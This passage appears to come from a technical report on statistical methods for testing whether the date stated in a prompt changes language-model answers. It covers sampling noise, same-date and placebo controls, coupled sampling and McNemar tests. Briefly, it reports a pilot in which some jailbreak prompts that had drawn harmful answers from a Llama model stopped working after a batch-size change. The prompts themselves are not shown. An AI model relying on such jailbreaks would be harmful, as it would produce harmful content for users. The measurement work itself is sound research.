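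The balance between prediction noise and data noise depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Lowering the temperature may therefore help less than expected, because most of the remaining noise is data noise, which repeated answers can't remove.

These figures compare different models. One model under two dates should behave more consistently than two models do, so V_d should be smaller and repeated answers more useful. This is only a plausible guess, because neither of the two 2026 date studies drew repeated answers with different random seeds. A pilot can estimate V_d by subtracting 2V_s/K from the variance of the observed differences across items. The subtraction matters a great deal when K is small. With five answers per question on MATH500,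 Wang found that an estimate without this kind of correction had a typical error of 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

### What remains at temperature zero

At temperature zero the software makes no random choices, but answers can still change with the computing conditions. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, and numerical precision determines how much it rounds. These differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

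Answers can stay the same if nothing else changes either. Zahran and colleagues reran the baseline date for all 24 combinations of model and benchmark and reproduced every response exactly. But small technical changes did alter responses in a pilot with 32 of their 786 jailbreak prompts, which had previously gotten Llama-3.2-3B to give harmful answers. Upgrading the Transformers library changed 10 responses, and raising the batch size from 1 to 4 changed 28. With the larger batch, 9 of the 32 jailbreaks stopped working.

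Of the 786 jailbreaks, between 15% and 32% failed when the stated date changed to one of eight random plausible dates. In the small pilot, changing only the batch size made 28% fail, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 45%. The pilot therefore gives no sign that changing the date is more disruptive than changing the batch size. All these prompts were chosen because they had succeeded once, so any disturbance could only lower the success rate.

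Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) found much less variation at temperature zero, though they weren't deliberately changing the computing conditions. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, they generated three programs for each of 324 combinations of model and coding task. The test results differed among the three programs for only 2 combinations, and they attribute those differences to rounding on the graphics processor.

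Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got identical scores when they repeated their daily runs of GPT-5.1 at temperature zero with reasoning turned off. The runs covered three benchmarks over seven days, so 21 pairs of scores matched. Newly correct and newly wrong answers could have cancelled out in a few pairs, but probably not in all 21. If reruns changed an average of one answer from right to wrong or wrong to right in every five pairs, with both directions equally likely, the chance that all 21 pairs would match is about 2%. This stability may not extend beyond multiple-choice questions, because a model that writes long answers has many more opportunities to diverge.

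Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also compared the date with three technical settings, using Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. The standard deviation of the accuracy scores, as a percentage of their mean, was 0.78% across the dates of 2024, 0.61% across eight batch sizes, 0.52% across three levels of numerical precision and 0.48% across three types of GPU. They conclude that the date matters more than the other three. The evidence for this is weak, because eight scores give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the eight batch-size scores behave like random draws from a normal distribution, the 95% interval around 0.61% runs from about 0.4% to 1.2%, which includes the 0.78% for dates. The intervals for precision and GPU type are even wider, because each has only three scores.

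### Why stable answers can be misleading

Greedy decoding makes the measured sampling variance zero without making the model any more certain. Suppose the model gives the correct letter a probability of 51% and a wrong letter 49% under the baseline date, and these probabilities are swapped under another date. With greedy decoding, accuracy on that question falls from 100% to 0%. With sampling at temperature 1, expected accuracy falls by only 2 points, from 51% to 49%.

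Many of the answer changes in the date studies seem to come from questions the model was unsure about. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' MMLU results, Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen letter an average probability of 84% when its answer was the same on every date, and 42% when its answer changed. All nine models gave lower average probabilities to the answers that changed, although Gemma 3 4B still averaged 89% on them.

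The variance formula also applies to greedy decoding. V_s is zero and each item's date effect is 0, +1 or −1, so V_d is roughly equal to the churn if gains and losses nearly cancel. Zahran and colleagues found a median churn of 6.6% between plausible dates. At that rate, the standard error for 500 items is about 1.1 points, and rerunning the same items won't lower it.

A fixed random seed hides sampling variance in a similar way. For their mathematics, programming and translation tasks, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues sampled at each model's default temperature with one fixed seed. Repeated runs under the same date matched exactly, so they attribute all remaining variation to the date. Changing the date did change the answers for that seed. But each date received only one draw from its range of possible answers, and a slight change in the probabilities can produce a very different draw. A date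 that scored well with this seed might therefore score badly with another. Repeating the whole experiment with several seeds would show which differences persist.

When the answer is a single letter and the software reports probabilities, the experimenter can avoid the problem by using the probability of the correct letter as the outcome. One run then gives the item's expected score, as though K were infinite.

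### The same-date control

A same-date control is a second run with the date unchanged. The experimenter should mix its calls in with the experiment's other calls and, if the model samples its tokens, use fresh random numbers for the control.

The experimenter should repeat the runs for both dates, because a date can change how variable a model's answers are as well as how accurate they are. With two runs per date, the experimenter can average the churn between dates over the four possible pairings and subtract the average of the two same-date churns. The expected excess is the average of the squared true date effects. If the date has no effect, the expected excess is zero, although chance can make the measured excess negative.

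With the values assumed earlier, the same-date churn is 20%. If the date's effects on different items cancel on average, the churn between dates is 20.5%, only half a point higher, even though the date typically moves each item's probability by 7 points. The churn from one pair of runs on 500 items has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the experiment would almost certainly fail to detect the difference. Raw churn is therefore a poor measure of a date effect when the software samples its tokens.

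The same-date runs also test the analysis. If the experimenter compares many pairs of them as though their dates differed, about 5% should give a p-value below 0.05. A much higher share means the standard errors are too small, perhaps because the service drifted or because repeated answers were counted as separate items.

For greedy decoding, an exact rerun is a simple control. Zahran and colleagues' exact reruns changed nothing, so the date caused all the churn they measured between dates. They then compared this churn with the effect of changes that nobody would consider meaningful. Keeping the date fixed, they reduced the batch size from 32 to 8. They also repeated their refusal test of 100 harmless and 100 unsafe requests with the prompts shuffled into different batches. The table gives the percentage of outcomes that changed.

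| Model | Benchmarks: two plausible dates | Benchmarks: one day apart | Benchmarks: same date, different batch size | Refusal test: two plausible dates | Refusal test: same date, reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.0 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.3 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 15.9 | 16.0 | 16.4 | 10.2 | 8.0 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 5.9 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
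| Mistral-24B | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 9.5 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 14.0 | 9.0 |

Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, moving the date by one day changed a median of 4.3% of outcomes, and changing the batch size changed a median of 4.2%. Zahran and colleagues detected no difference between the two (p ≈ 0.5). For most of these models, a one-day change of date seems to be about as disruptive as the rounding differences caused by a new batch size. The clearest sign of a larger effect is in the two Llama models, where switching between two plausible dates changed 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points more outcomes than changing the batch size did.

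In the refusal test, SmolLM3 and gpt-oss account for most of the outcomes that changed between dates, but 8% and 9% of their outcomes, respectively, also changed when only the batches were different. Without this control, a reader might have attributed the 14% of gpt-oss's outcomes that changed between dates entirely to an unusual sensitivity to dates. The 5-point difference is uncertain because the control is a single rerun, in which 18 of 200 outcomes changed. Most of gpt-oss's changes between dates were also in whether it reached a final answer. Among the prompts it answered under both dates, only 1.5% of outcomes changed.

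Researchers can use placebo edits, small changes unrelated to the date, to test whether the date matters more than other words in the prompt. Changing the batch size can't test this because it leaves the prompt untouched.

### Comparing whole distributions of answers

A date might change what a model writes without changing its score. Rauba and colleagues propose a test for this kind of problem that compares many answers to each version of a prompt. The test could be applied to dates.

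1. Collect k answers under each date.
2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and measure the similarity between pairs of answers.
3. Compare the similarities among the baseline answers with the similarities between baseline answers and answers under the other date. Rauba and colleagues summarise the gap with a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the two sets of similarities have the same distribution.
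4. Shuffle the date labels among the 2k answers many times and recalculate the gap each time. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give a gap at least as large as the real one.

The shuffling works because, if the date has no effect, every assignment of labels is equally likely. It also shows how large a gap ordinary variation between answers can produce, which can be well above zero. When Rauba and colleagues gave GPT-4 a medical question and told it to act as a doctor, the gap was 0.22, which was not statistically significant. When they told it to act as a comedian, the gap was 0.32, which was significant.

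The test needs more than a few answers per date. With three, there are only 20 ways to assign the date labels, so the p-value can't fall much below 0.05. The result also depends on the measure of similarity. The embeddings of "the answer is A" and "the answer is B" may be nearly identical, so this test suits essays and advice better than multiple-choice questions. Rauba and colleagues note that a non-significant result means only that the test found no shift in meaning by the chosen measure. They also found changes harder to detect in longer prompts, which is a concern when the date is one line in a long system prompt.

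### Sharing random numbers between dates

Another way to reduce noise is to use the same random numbers when sampling answers for both dates. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) used this method to compare models in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. At each step, their software draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to the logarithm of that token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Both models use the same random numbers, but each still samples according to its own probabilities.

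Using shared rather than independent random numbers for the two dates leaves the expected value of the average difference in score unchanged and reduces its variance by twice the covariance between the two scores. For example, suppose a model chooses between two single-token answers and is right 70% of the time under one date and 80% under another. The outcomes differ 38% of the time, in both directions, with independent random numbers, but only 10% of the time, always in favour of the second date, with shared ones.

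When Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on computer science questions, using the same random numbers to sample from both models gave the same precision with 40% fewer samples. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models and almost disappeared for very different ones. It should be among the largest when one model is given two nearby dates, though Corvelo Benz and colleagues did not test changes to the prompt.

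Sharing random numbers between two runs can lose much of its benefit once the texts diverge, because the same numbers then apply to different sentences. In one of Khanbayov and Kurban's experiments, which used a coupling designed to keep the texts identical for as long as possible, 73% of pairs had diverged within 256 tokens and 93.5% within 1,024. Across their experiments, the method still reduced the variance by a factor of 1.2 to 3.8 compared with using the same prompts alone. But they were comparing sampling rules that act on the same probabilities, whereas a change of date can alter the probabilities from the first token. Zahran and colleagues found that even with greedy decoding, a one-day change altered the text of a median 62% of final answers. Shared random numbers should therefore help most with short answers.

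The way two runs share randomness also matters. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) compares methods on two sets of token probabilities that overlap by 82%. The best possible method picks the same token in both runs 82% of the time. A simpler method, which uses a shared random number to find a position in a fixed list of tokens, does so 41% or 60% of the time, depending on how the probabilities differ. The best method needs both sets of probabilities at every step, so the two runs have to proceed side by side.

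Sharing random numbers also changes the churn, from 38% to 10% in the example, so an experimenter can't compare it with the churn in a same-date control that used independent random numbers. Sharing them in the control doesn't help either, because two runs with the same date and the same random numbers should match exactly. The average score difference, measured repeatedly over several seeds, is a better outcome for this design.

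Each item should have its own seed, used under both dates. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B answered every question in a run with the same seed. The shared random numbers pushed the answers towards the same letters, so the shares of A, B, C and D varied between runs 11.8 times as much as they would have if the questions were independent. The gains and losses happened to cancel in the total score, but they might not on a test where one letter is correct more often than the others.

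## Would any other small edit change the answers as much?

Answers may differ more between two dates than between two runs with the same date, but the difference may have little to do with the date. Replacing "July" with "December" changes the prompt's tokens as well as the month, and many edits that don't change a prompt's meaning still change a language model's answers.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, made small edits to six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded how far accuracy fell under the most damaging edit of each kind. Typos and similar errors lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5, while paraphrases lowered it by 0.4 and 5.7. For Llama 3.1 8B, padding the prompt with characters such as quotation marks or newlines lowered accuracy by 21.6 points, and paraphrasing did not lower it at all. A date effect of 5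 points in Llama would therefore be larger than the effect of paraphrasing but much smaller than that of padding.

Some of this sensitivity may come from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025) tried 12 prompt templates on seven models and traced much of the variation to scoring methods that fail to recognize correct answers in unexpected wording. Changing the date can also change a model's wording, so an experimenter should read a sample of the responses whose scores changed before concluding that the answers changed.

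### Every edit changes more than one thing

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every prompt edit is a compound treatment, a term from causal inference, because it combines the thing the researcher wants to change with the words that express it. For example, a researcher could change a patient's gender by replacing the pronouns or by stating the gender. If the model responds differently to these two edits, "the effect of gender" has no single value. Dates have the same problem, since "14 Dec 2026" and "2026-12-14" name the same day in different tokens.

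Their remedy is to compare the edit of interest with a meaning-preserving edit of similar size. They used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, excluding any in which gender was clinically relevant. They swapped the gender terms in each question and, separately, had GPT-5.2 paraphrase one sentence of the original so that about the same share of tokens changed. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions after the gender swap and 14.1% after the paraphrase, a difference of about seven questions (p = 0.27). Without the paraphrases, the 14.9% would have looked like strong evidence that gender affects the model's answers.

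A 70-billion-parameter version changed fewer answers, 7.4% after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, but this time the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Researchers can therefore use the comparison to detect a small effect as well as to dismiss an apparent one. The 6.0% rate also suggests that most of the 7.4% was general sensitivity to edits.

The two edits have to be similar in size because larger edits change more answers. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the tokens in descriptions of patients, Llama-3.1-8B changed 6% of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home. When they paraphrased 60%, it changed 14%.

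They then reanalysed MedPerturb, a dataset whose creators had reported that gender and writing style influence medical advice from language models. It has 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes-or-no questions about care. The edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, or made the writing more uncertain or more colourful. They compared these edits with matched paraphrases on two Llama models, using five measures of change, for 120 tests in total. Only five were significant after correction for multiple testing, all for colourful writing on the smaller model. With 100 descriptions, the tests could have missed modest effects.

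Yang and colleagues also compared the same edits with repeated answers to the unchanged prompt, the equivalent of a same-date control. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than rerunning the prompt did, but in 12 of those 14 it changed them no more than a paraphrase did. Some of the drop from 14 to 2 may reflect differences between the two tests, because one used sampled answers and the other relied mainly on answer probabilities. Even so, a researcher using only reruns as a control would have reported many effects that a paraphrase could match.

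### The paired test

The test works like this when applied to dates.

1. Run each item with the baseline prompt, with a new date, and with a placebo edit.
2. For each item, measure how far the new date moved the answer from its baseline, and how far the placebo moved it.
3. Subtract the placebo's distance from the date's distance.
4. Average these differences over all items and divide by their standard error to test whether the average is above zero.

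In symbols, the difference for item i is

Δᵢ = d(baselineᵢ, dateᵢ) − d(baselineᵢ, placeboᵢ),

where d is the chosen measure of distance. Subtracting within items reduces noise because an item on which the model is unsure tends to move under both edits.

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of items whose answer changes, which is churn with the chosen answer as the outcome. Yang and colleagues prefer measures that use the probability the model gives to each answer, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of answer probabilities P and Q with average M, this is

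JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P log₂(P/M).

It reaches its maximum of 1 when P and Q have no answer in common.

Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%. The answer stays the same, so the flip rate doesn't count the change, even though the divergence is 0.021. If another edit lowers the probability from 51% to 49%, the answer flips and the flip rate counts it, although the divergence is only 0.0003.

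Yang and colleagues checked how much this matters by adding artificial effects of known size to real model outputs. The divergence reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate detected only about 5% of the time, no more often than it gave false positives. The contrast was greatest for a question that the smaller Llama model answered "yes" in 99 of 100 cases, because hardly any answers were close to flipping. But these measures need the probabilities of short answers, so they don't suit essays and can't be used with the providers that don't reveal probabilities.

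A good test should also detect effects that certainly exist. After swapping the patient's gender, Yang and colleagues asked, "Is this patient male?" The two Llama models changed 87% and 96% of their answers, far more than after a paraphrase. When the researchers instead raised the patient's age by one year, four of the five measures showed no significant effect on the smaller model, and the fifth was only just significant (p = 0.046). A date experiment can include questions about the number of days until a deadline to serve the same purpose as the gender question.

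### Placebo edits for dates

A placebo edit should resemble the date change in everything except the feature under study. Suppose the baseline system prompt contains an instruction, a date, a location and a request number, and the experimenter wants to know whether changing the date from July to December affects the answers. Each edited prompt changes only one line.

| Edit | Example | What it means if this changes answers as much as December does |
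|---|---|---|
| Another day in the same month | 14 July → 15 July | There is no sign that the month matters |
| A different location | Leeds → Derby | The effect may not be specific to dates |
| A different number | Request 4107 → 4112 | The model may react to any change in digits |
| A reworded instruction | "helpful assistant" → "useful assistant" | The model may react to any change in the system prompt |

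The location should not affect the answers, so two towns in the same country are better than two countries with different laws or spelling. The placebo edits should change about as many tokens as the date edit does and appear near the date in the prompt.

A placebo that changes a number is worth including because edits to numbers may be unusually disruptive. In *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), Mistral-7B changed 63.1% of its answers when numbers were reformatted, compared with 27.3% for the other type of meaning-preserving edit. Changing the digits in a date might have a similar effect, even if the date's meaning has no influence on the answers.

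Zahran and colleagues in effect tried the same-month placebo when they moved the date by a single day. The size of the shift made little difference for their four models outside the Llama family. For the two Llama models, the one-day shift changed only about half as many outcomes as a switch between two random plausible dates, and it changed fewer on every benchmark.

Two random dates usually differ in more tokens than two consecutive days do, which could explain part of the Llama result. But the month also seems to matter. January dates shifted Llama-3.2-3B's output probabilities five times as much as its median date did, while dates in July, the month of the baseline, shifted them half as much. Every month contained a similar mix of days and years, so the number of changed tokens doesn't explain why January stands out. January is the farthest month from July and also the one just after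 the model's stated cutoff of December 2023. Zahran and colleagues note that they would need a second baseline date to separate these explanations. The only other text they edited was the cutoff line, and they say their results don't show that the date is special.

An experiment needs more than one placebo of each kind. Yang and colleagues wrote a different paraphrase for each question, so the peculiarities of individual paraphrases averaged out. But a placebo in the system prompt is usually the same for every item. Adding items then gives a more precise estimate of the effect of "useful assistant", but that edit may have an unusually small effect.

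The experimenter can make many placebo edits and rank the date edit among them by how much each changes the answers. Suppose there are 19 placebos of similar size. If the date edit were just another edit of the same kind, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of causing the largest change, so ranking first corresponds to p = 0.05. A lower p-value requires more placebos, however many items the experiment has.

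### How the date compares with other changes

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the date with the wording of the system prompt and the order of the answer options, as well as with batch size, precision and hardware. The table gives the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

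| What changed | Settings | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | All of 2024 | 0.78 | 2.56 |
| Wording of the system prompt | 6 | 0.78 | 3.54 |
| Order of the answer options | 5 | 0.75 | 3.12 |
| Batch size | 8 | 0.61 | 2.00 |
| Numerical precision | 3 | 0.52 | 2.54 |
| Type of GPU | 3 | 0.48 | 1.60 |

Changing the date affected accuracy exactly as much as changing the wording of the system prompt. Both had a coefficient of variation of 0.78%, which is a standard deviation of about half a percentage point when accuracy is near 67%. Wording and option order affected calibration error more than the date did, and precision affected it almost as much as the date.

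The exact tie in accuracy is partly luck. With only six wordings, the 95% interval around their 0.78% is wide, from about 0.5% to 1.9% if the scores are roughly normal. The wordings also differed much more than the dates did. One was an empty prompt, and another described a highly intelligent assistant that specialises in multiple-choice questions. The date may therefore be more disruptive per token than the wording. Alternatively, almost any edit may be enough to change the answers to questions on which the model is unsure, so a larger edit would add little.

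Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that developers may train models with a fixed system prompt, which would make the models sensitive to any change in it. Their results fit this explanation but don't test it. A direct test would compare otherwise identical models, some trained with a fixed system prompt and others with varied ones.

Changing the user's location in the system prompt affected Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU results about as much as changing the date did. The paper describes this experiment as preliminary, and it covers only one model and one benchmark. When the date was left out, accuracy for all nine models on all three multiple-choice benchmarks fell within the range of scores across the dates of 2024.

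These results suggest that, for accuracy on multiple-choice questions, changing the date is one of many small edits with similar effects. The date still deserves attention in practice because it changes every day without anyone editing the prompt. By contrast, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no model or API that inserts the user's location.

### Size and direction

No placebo edit is perfectly neutral, since a paraphrase can make a patient sound more worried and "useful" doesn't mean quite the same as "helpful". Yang and colleagues accept this and point out that it makes their test conservative, because the effect of the edit being tested has to exceed a baseline that includes some real effects of meaning. The test would therefore miss a real effect of a date if it were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

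This may have happened in their reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a set of scenarios in which a model makes a yes-or-no decision about a person. They compared a white 60-year-old man with 14 other profiles in 70 scenarios. Describing the man as Black raised Llama-3.1-70B's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00, enough to raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no".) But none of the 14 profiles changed the answers significantly more than a matched paraphrase did.

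Those tests measured how far the answers moved, but not in which direction. If paraphrases push some answers up and others down while a change of race mostly pushes them up, the distances can be equal even though the model treats the two groups differently. The result shows that the model is about as sensitive to paraphrasing as to race, but it doesn't rule out a consistent bias.

A date can lower a model's score even if it changes no more outcomes than a placebo edit. Suppose that a December date and a placebo each change 30 of 500 outcomes. The placebo turns 15 right answers wrong and 15 wrong answers right, while December turns 24 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right. Churn, the share of outcomes that change, is 6% in both cases, so a test that compares churn finds no difference. But December lowers the score by 3.6 points, and if changes in either direction were equally likely,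 a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur only about once in 700 experiments.

Yang and colleagues found a small but consistent effect of gender in Bias-in-Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. They asked Qwen3-32B whether each of 4,472 people was a professor or a nurse. Swapping the person's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. But swapping from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by an average of 0.49, with a p-value far below 10⁻²⁰. A shift of that size would turn a 50% chance into 38%. The shift rarely changed an answer because the model was usually confident. About half the swaps went from female to male, so any general tendency of edits to favour one profession would have cancelled out.

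A date experiment can test the direction of a change in the answers if the experimenter predicts it in advance, for example that answers will be shorter in December. A placebo edit such as "useful assistant" might also shorten answers consistently, so the experimenter should compare the average change under December with the average change under each placebo, keeping the plus and minus signs.

It also helps to write the December date in several ways, such as with different days, different years and a digits-only format. If answers get shorter under all of them, the effect is unlikely to come from particular tokens. If they get shorter only under "14 Dec 2026", the experiment has found an effect of that string rather than of December.

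So far, accuracy scores show no sign that a given date shifts different models in the same direction. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same benchmark and found that a given date moved both scores to the same side of their yearly averages 51% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They found the same figure when they compared two benchmarks for the same model.

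The accuracy of individual models may still depend on the time of year. Across the 27 combinations of model and benchmark, the correlation between accuracy and the day of the year ranged from −0.40 to 0.53, with a median of 0.02. If scores for different days were independent, few correlations would fall outside about ±0.1. The range could be this wide if dates in the same month tended to shift a model's score in the same direction.

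Even a consistent effect of December doesn't show which feature of December matters. Survey experiments have the same problem. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, showed that calling a country "a democracy" also changes people's beliefs about where it is. Language models can make similar inferences. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, used models to simulate shoppers and found that changing one variable in the prompt systematically shifted others that the prompt left unspecified.

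A December date may suggest winter, holidays or a user in a hurry. Dafoe and colleagues recommend asking people about background facts that the edit should leave unchanged. An experimenter could similarly ask the model, under each date, whether the user is probably at work. Stating in every prompt that the user is at work would block that inference, but Dafoe and colleagues found that such details correct only the beliefs they mention and closely related ones. The experimenter could also repeat the comparison with the user in Sydney, where December is in summer. If winter explains the shorter answers, they should appear in July instead, but if the Christmas holidays explain them, they should still appear in December.

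## Do changed answers add up to a changed score?

A different date can change many of a model's answers but barely move its score. Zahran and colleagues measured both effects by giving six open models 96 items from each of four benchmarks: MMLU (four subjects), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), IFEval and HumanEval. The models answered every item under nine plausible dates (the baseline and eight random days from 2024 to 2026) with greedy decoding. For each of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the researchers averaged the churn and the size of the score shift over all 36 pairs of dates.

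The median churn was 6.6% (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 7.8%), and the highest was 23.7%. The score moved by a median of 2.3 points and by 5.0 at most. On HumanEval, SmolLM3's result changed on 20.5% of the problems, but its score moved by 3.5 points.

The wording changed far more often than the results did. Between two plausible dates, final answers differed by at least one character 38% of the time for Mistral-24B, 68% or 69% for four of the other models, and 81% for gpt-oss-20B. On MMLU and GSM8K, the answer itself changed on about 1.4 times as many items as switched between right and wrong (the churn), because a model can replace one wrong answer with another.

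Zahran and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-5.4, as a judge. For each of the 96 IFEval prompts, the judge compared a tested model's answer under the baseline date with that model's answers under two other plausible dates. They gave the judge each pair in both orders, without saying which answer came from which date, and counted a verdict only if the same answer won both times. When the two answers differed, the judge picked a winner in 61% to 73% of comparisons, depending on the model tested. In 12 comparisons of identical texts, it never picked a winner.

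The 12 controls show that the judge doesn't often pick a winner between identical answers. But two different answers to one prompt will often differ in quality, whatever made them differ, so these controls can't establish that the date matters more than other edits. A better control would compare two different answers produced under the same date, for example with two batch sizes. The 61% to 73% range also doesn't show which date led to better answers, and would be the same if each date won equally often.

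### Why gains and losses cancel

Suppose a test has n items and a share c of them changes between right and wrong when the date changes. Give an item +1 if it was gained, −1 if it was lost and 0 if its result stayed the same. If gains and losses are equally likely, these values have a mean of zero and a variance of c, since only the changed items contribute. The score shift is the average of n such values. If the items change independently, its standard deviation is therefore

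√(c/n).

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) derived the same formula for comparing a model with a more efficient version of itself. A normally distributed quantity with a mean of zero lies on average about 0.8 standard deviations from zero, so the average size of the shift is about 0.8√(c/n). With 96 items, the formula comes close to what Zahran and colleagues observed.

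| | Churn | Predicted shift (points) | Observed shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the 24 combinations | 6.6% | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| SmolLM3 on HumanEval | 20.5% | 3.7 | 3.5 |

A churn of 6.6% is about six items out of 96. If each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, six changes split three–three 31% of the time and four–two 47% of the time, so the score typically moves by about two items, or two percentage points. Gains and losses cancel more completely on a larger test. With the same churn on 10,000 items, 660 results would change, but the score would typically move by only 0.2 points.

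The same cancellation occurs when researchers change the model instead of the date. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reported that compressing a model often changed its accuracy by 2% or less while changing 5% or more of its answers. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, and found a median churn of 12.0% and a median score change of 2.2 points. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but some items had still changed in 128 of those. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 items, the compressed model got 34 items wrong that the original had got right, and 34 right that the original had got wrong.

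### What the agreement shows

The predicted and observed shifts agree, so a two-point gap between two dates on 96 items is no evidence that one date is worse. Balanced, independent changes would produce gaps of that size.

Gains and losses should be about equal over many pairs of dates, because most of the dates were chosen at random and neither date in a typical pair has any special status. The assumption that items change independently could fail, however. If some dates were bad for a model, they would change many answers in the same direction, and the shifts would be larger than the formula predicts. The median shift shows little sign of this.

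But the comparison is too coarse to rule out small effects. If every pair of dates had a true difference of one point, the predicted typical shift would rise only from 2.1 to 2.2 points. A true difference of two points would raise it to 2.7. An unusually large effect in one of the 24 combinations might also barely change the median.

With greedy decoding, the only randomness in this calculation comes from the choice of items. Wang gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions right. Even if each model always answers a given question the same way, the second is not reliably better, because another 100 questions could easily reverse the order. Changing the date can therefore repeatably change the ranking on a leaderboard with fixed questions, even if no date makes any model better or worse in general.

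Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues list 14,042 MMLU questions, but 16 of the 18 gaps between best and worst dates that they report for MMLU are whole multiples of 1/285, which suggests that they scored about 285 questions. Llama 3.1 8B's score varied across the dates of 2024 with a standard deviation of about half a point. According to the formula, balanced and independent changes could produce that variation on 285 questions with a churn below 2%. On all 14,042 questions, they would require a churn of about 77%, which is impossible for a model that gets two-thirds of the questions right, so the dates would have to have real effects on the score.

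Their figures for GSM8K have the same problem. The average gap between the best and worst dates was 7.75 points on GSM8K, against 2.52 on the multiple-choice tests, and they attribute the increase to longer answers. But eight of the nine GSM8K gaps are multiples of 1/132, which suggests that the test had only 132 questions. A smaller test would by itself make the gaps larger, so longer answers may explain only part of the increase.

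### The exact McNemar test

The coin-toss calculation used earlier for the Granite and Llama results is called the exact McNemar test. It uses only the discordant pairs, the items that are right under one date and wrong under the other. With L losses and G gains, the two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × [C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, s)] / 2ᵐ,

where m = L + G, s is the smaller of L and G, and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. If L equals G, p is 1.

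The table compares Llama-3.2-3B's result under the 1941 date with the result Zahran and colleagues report for a plausible date, on the same 96 MMLU items.

| Stated date | Losses | Gains | Score loss (points) | Calculation | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February 1941 | 19 | 1 | 18.8 | 2 × (1 + 20) / 1,048,576 | 0.00004 |
| 15 December 2024 | 8 | 2 | 6.2 | 2 × (1 + 10 + 45) / 1,024 | 0.11 |

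The loss under the 2024 date is a third as large as the loss under the 1941 date, but the evidence for it is far weaker. Ten tosses of a fair coin split 8–2 or more unevenly about one time in nine. The 2024 result was also the worst among six dates, so correcting for multiple dates would weaken the evidence further. The result doesn't show that the date is harmless, since a true loss of six points would often produce such a split.

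The 86 items that didn't change affect the size of the loss but not the p-value. If the same ten items had changed in a test of 960, the loss would have been 0.6 points instead of 6.2. The experimenter should therefore report the score shift and its confidence interval along with the p-value.

Both scores come from the same items, and an analysis that treats them as coming from different sets loses precision. For the December date, the standard error of the difference would be 6.8 points, compared with 3.2 when the analysis uses the changes in individual items.

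The exact test's false-positive rate is usually below the chosen threshold because the number of losses can only be a whole number. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated this rate in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a threshold of 5%, it averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's p-value. For the December date, this lowers p from 0.109 to 0.065. For five losses and no gains, it lowers p from 0.063 to 0.031, which makes the result significant at 5%. The mid-p test isn't guaranteed to keep the false-positive rate below the threshold, but the rate stayed below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios. The experimenter should choose between the two versions before seeing the results.

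Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test, which tests only for a drop in score, because they want to know whether a cheaper version of a model is worse. A new date could raise or lower a score, so a date experiment needs a two-sided test unless the experimenter predicted the direction in advance.

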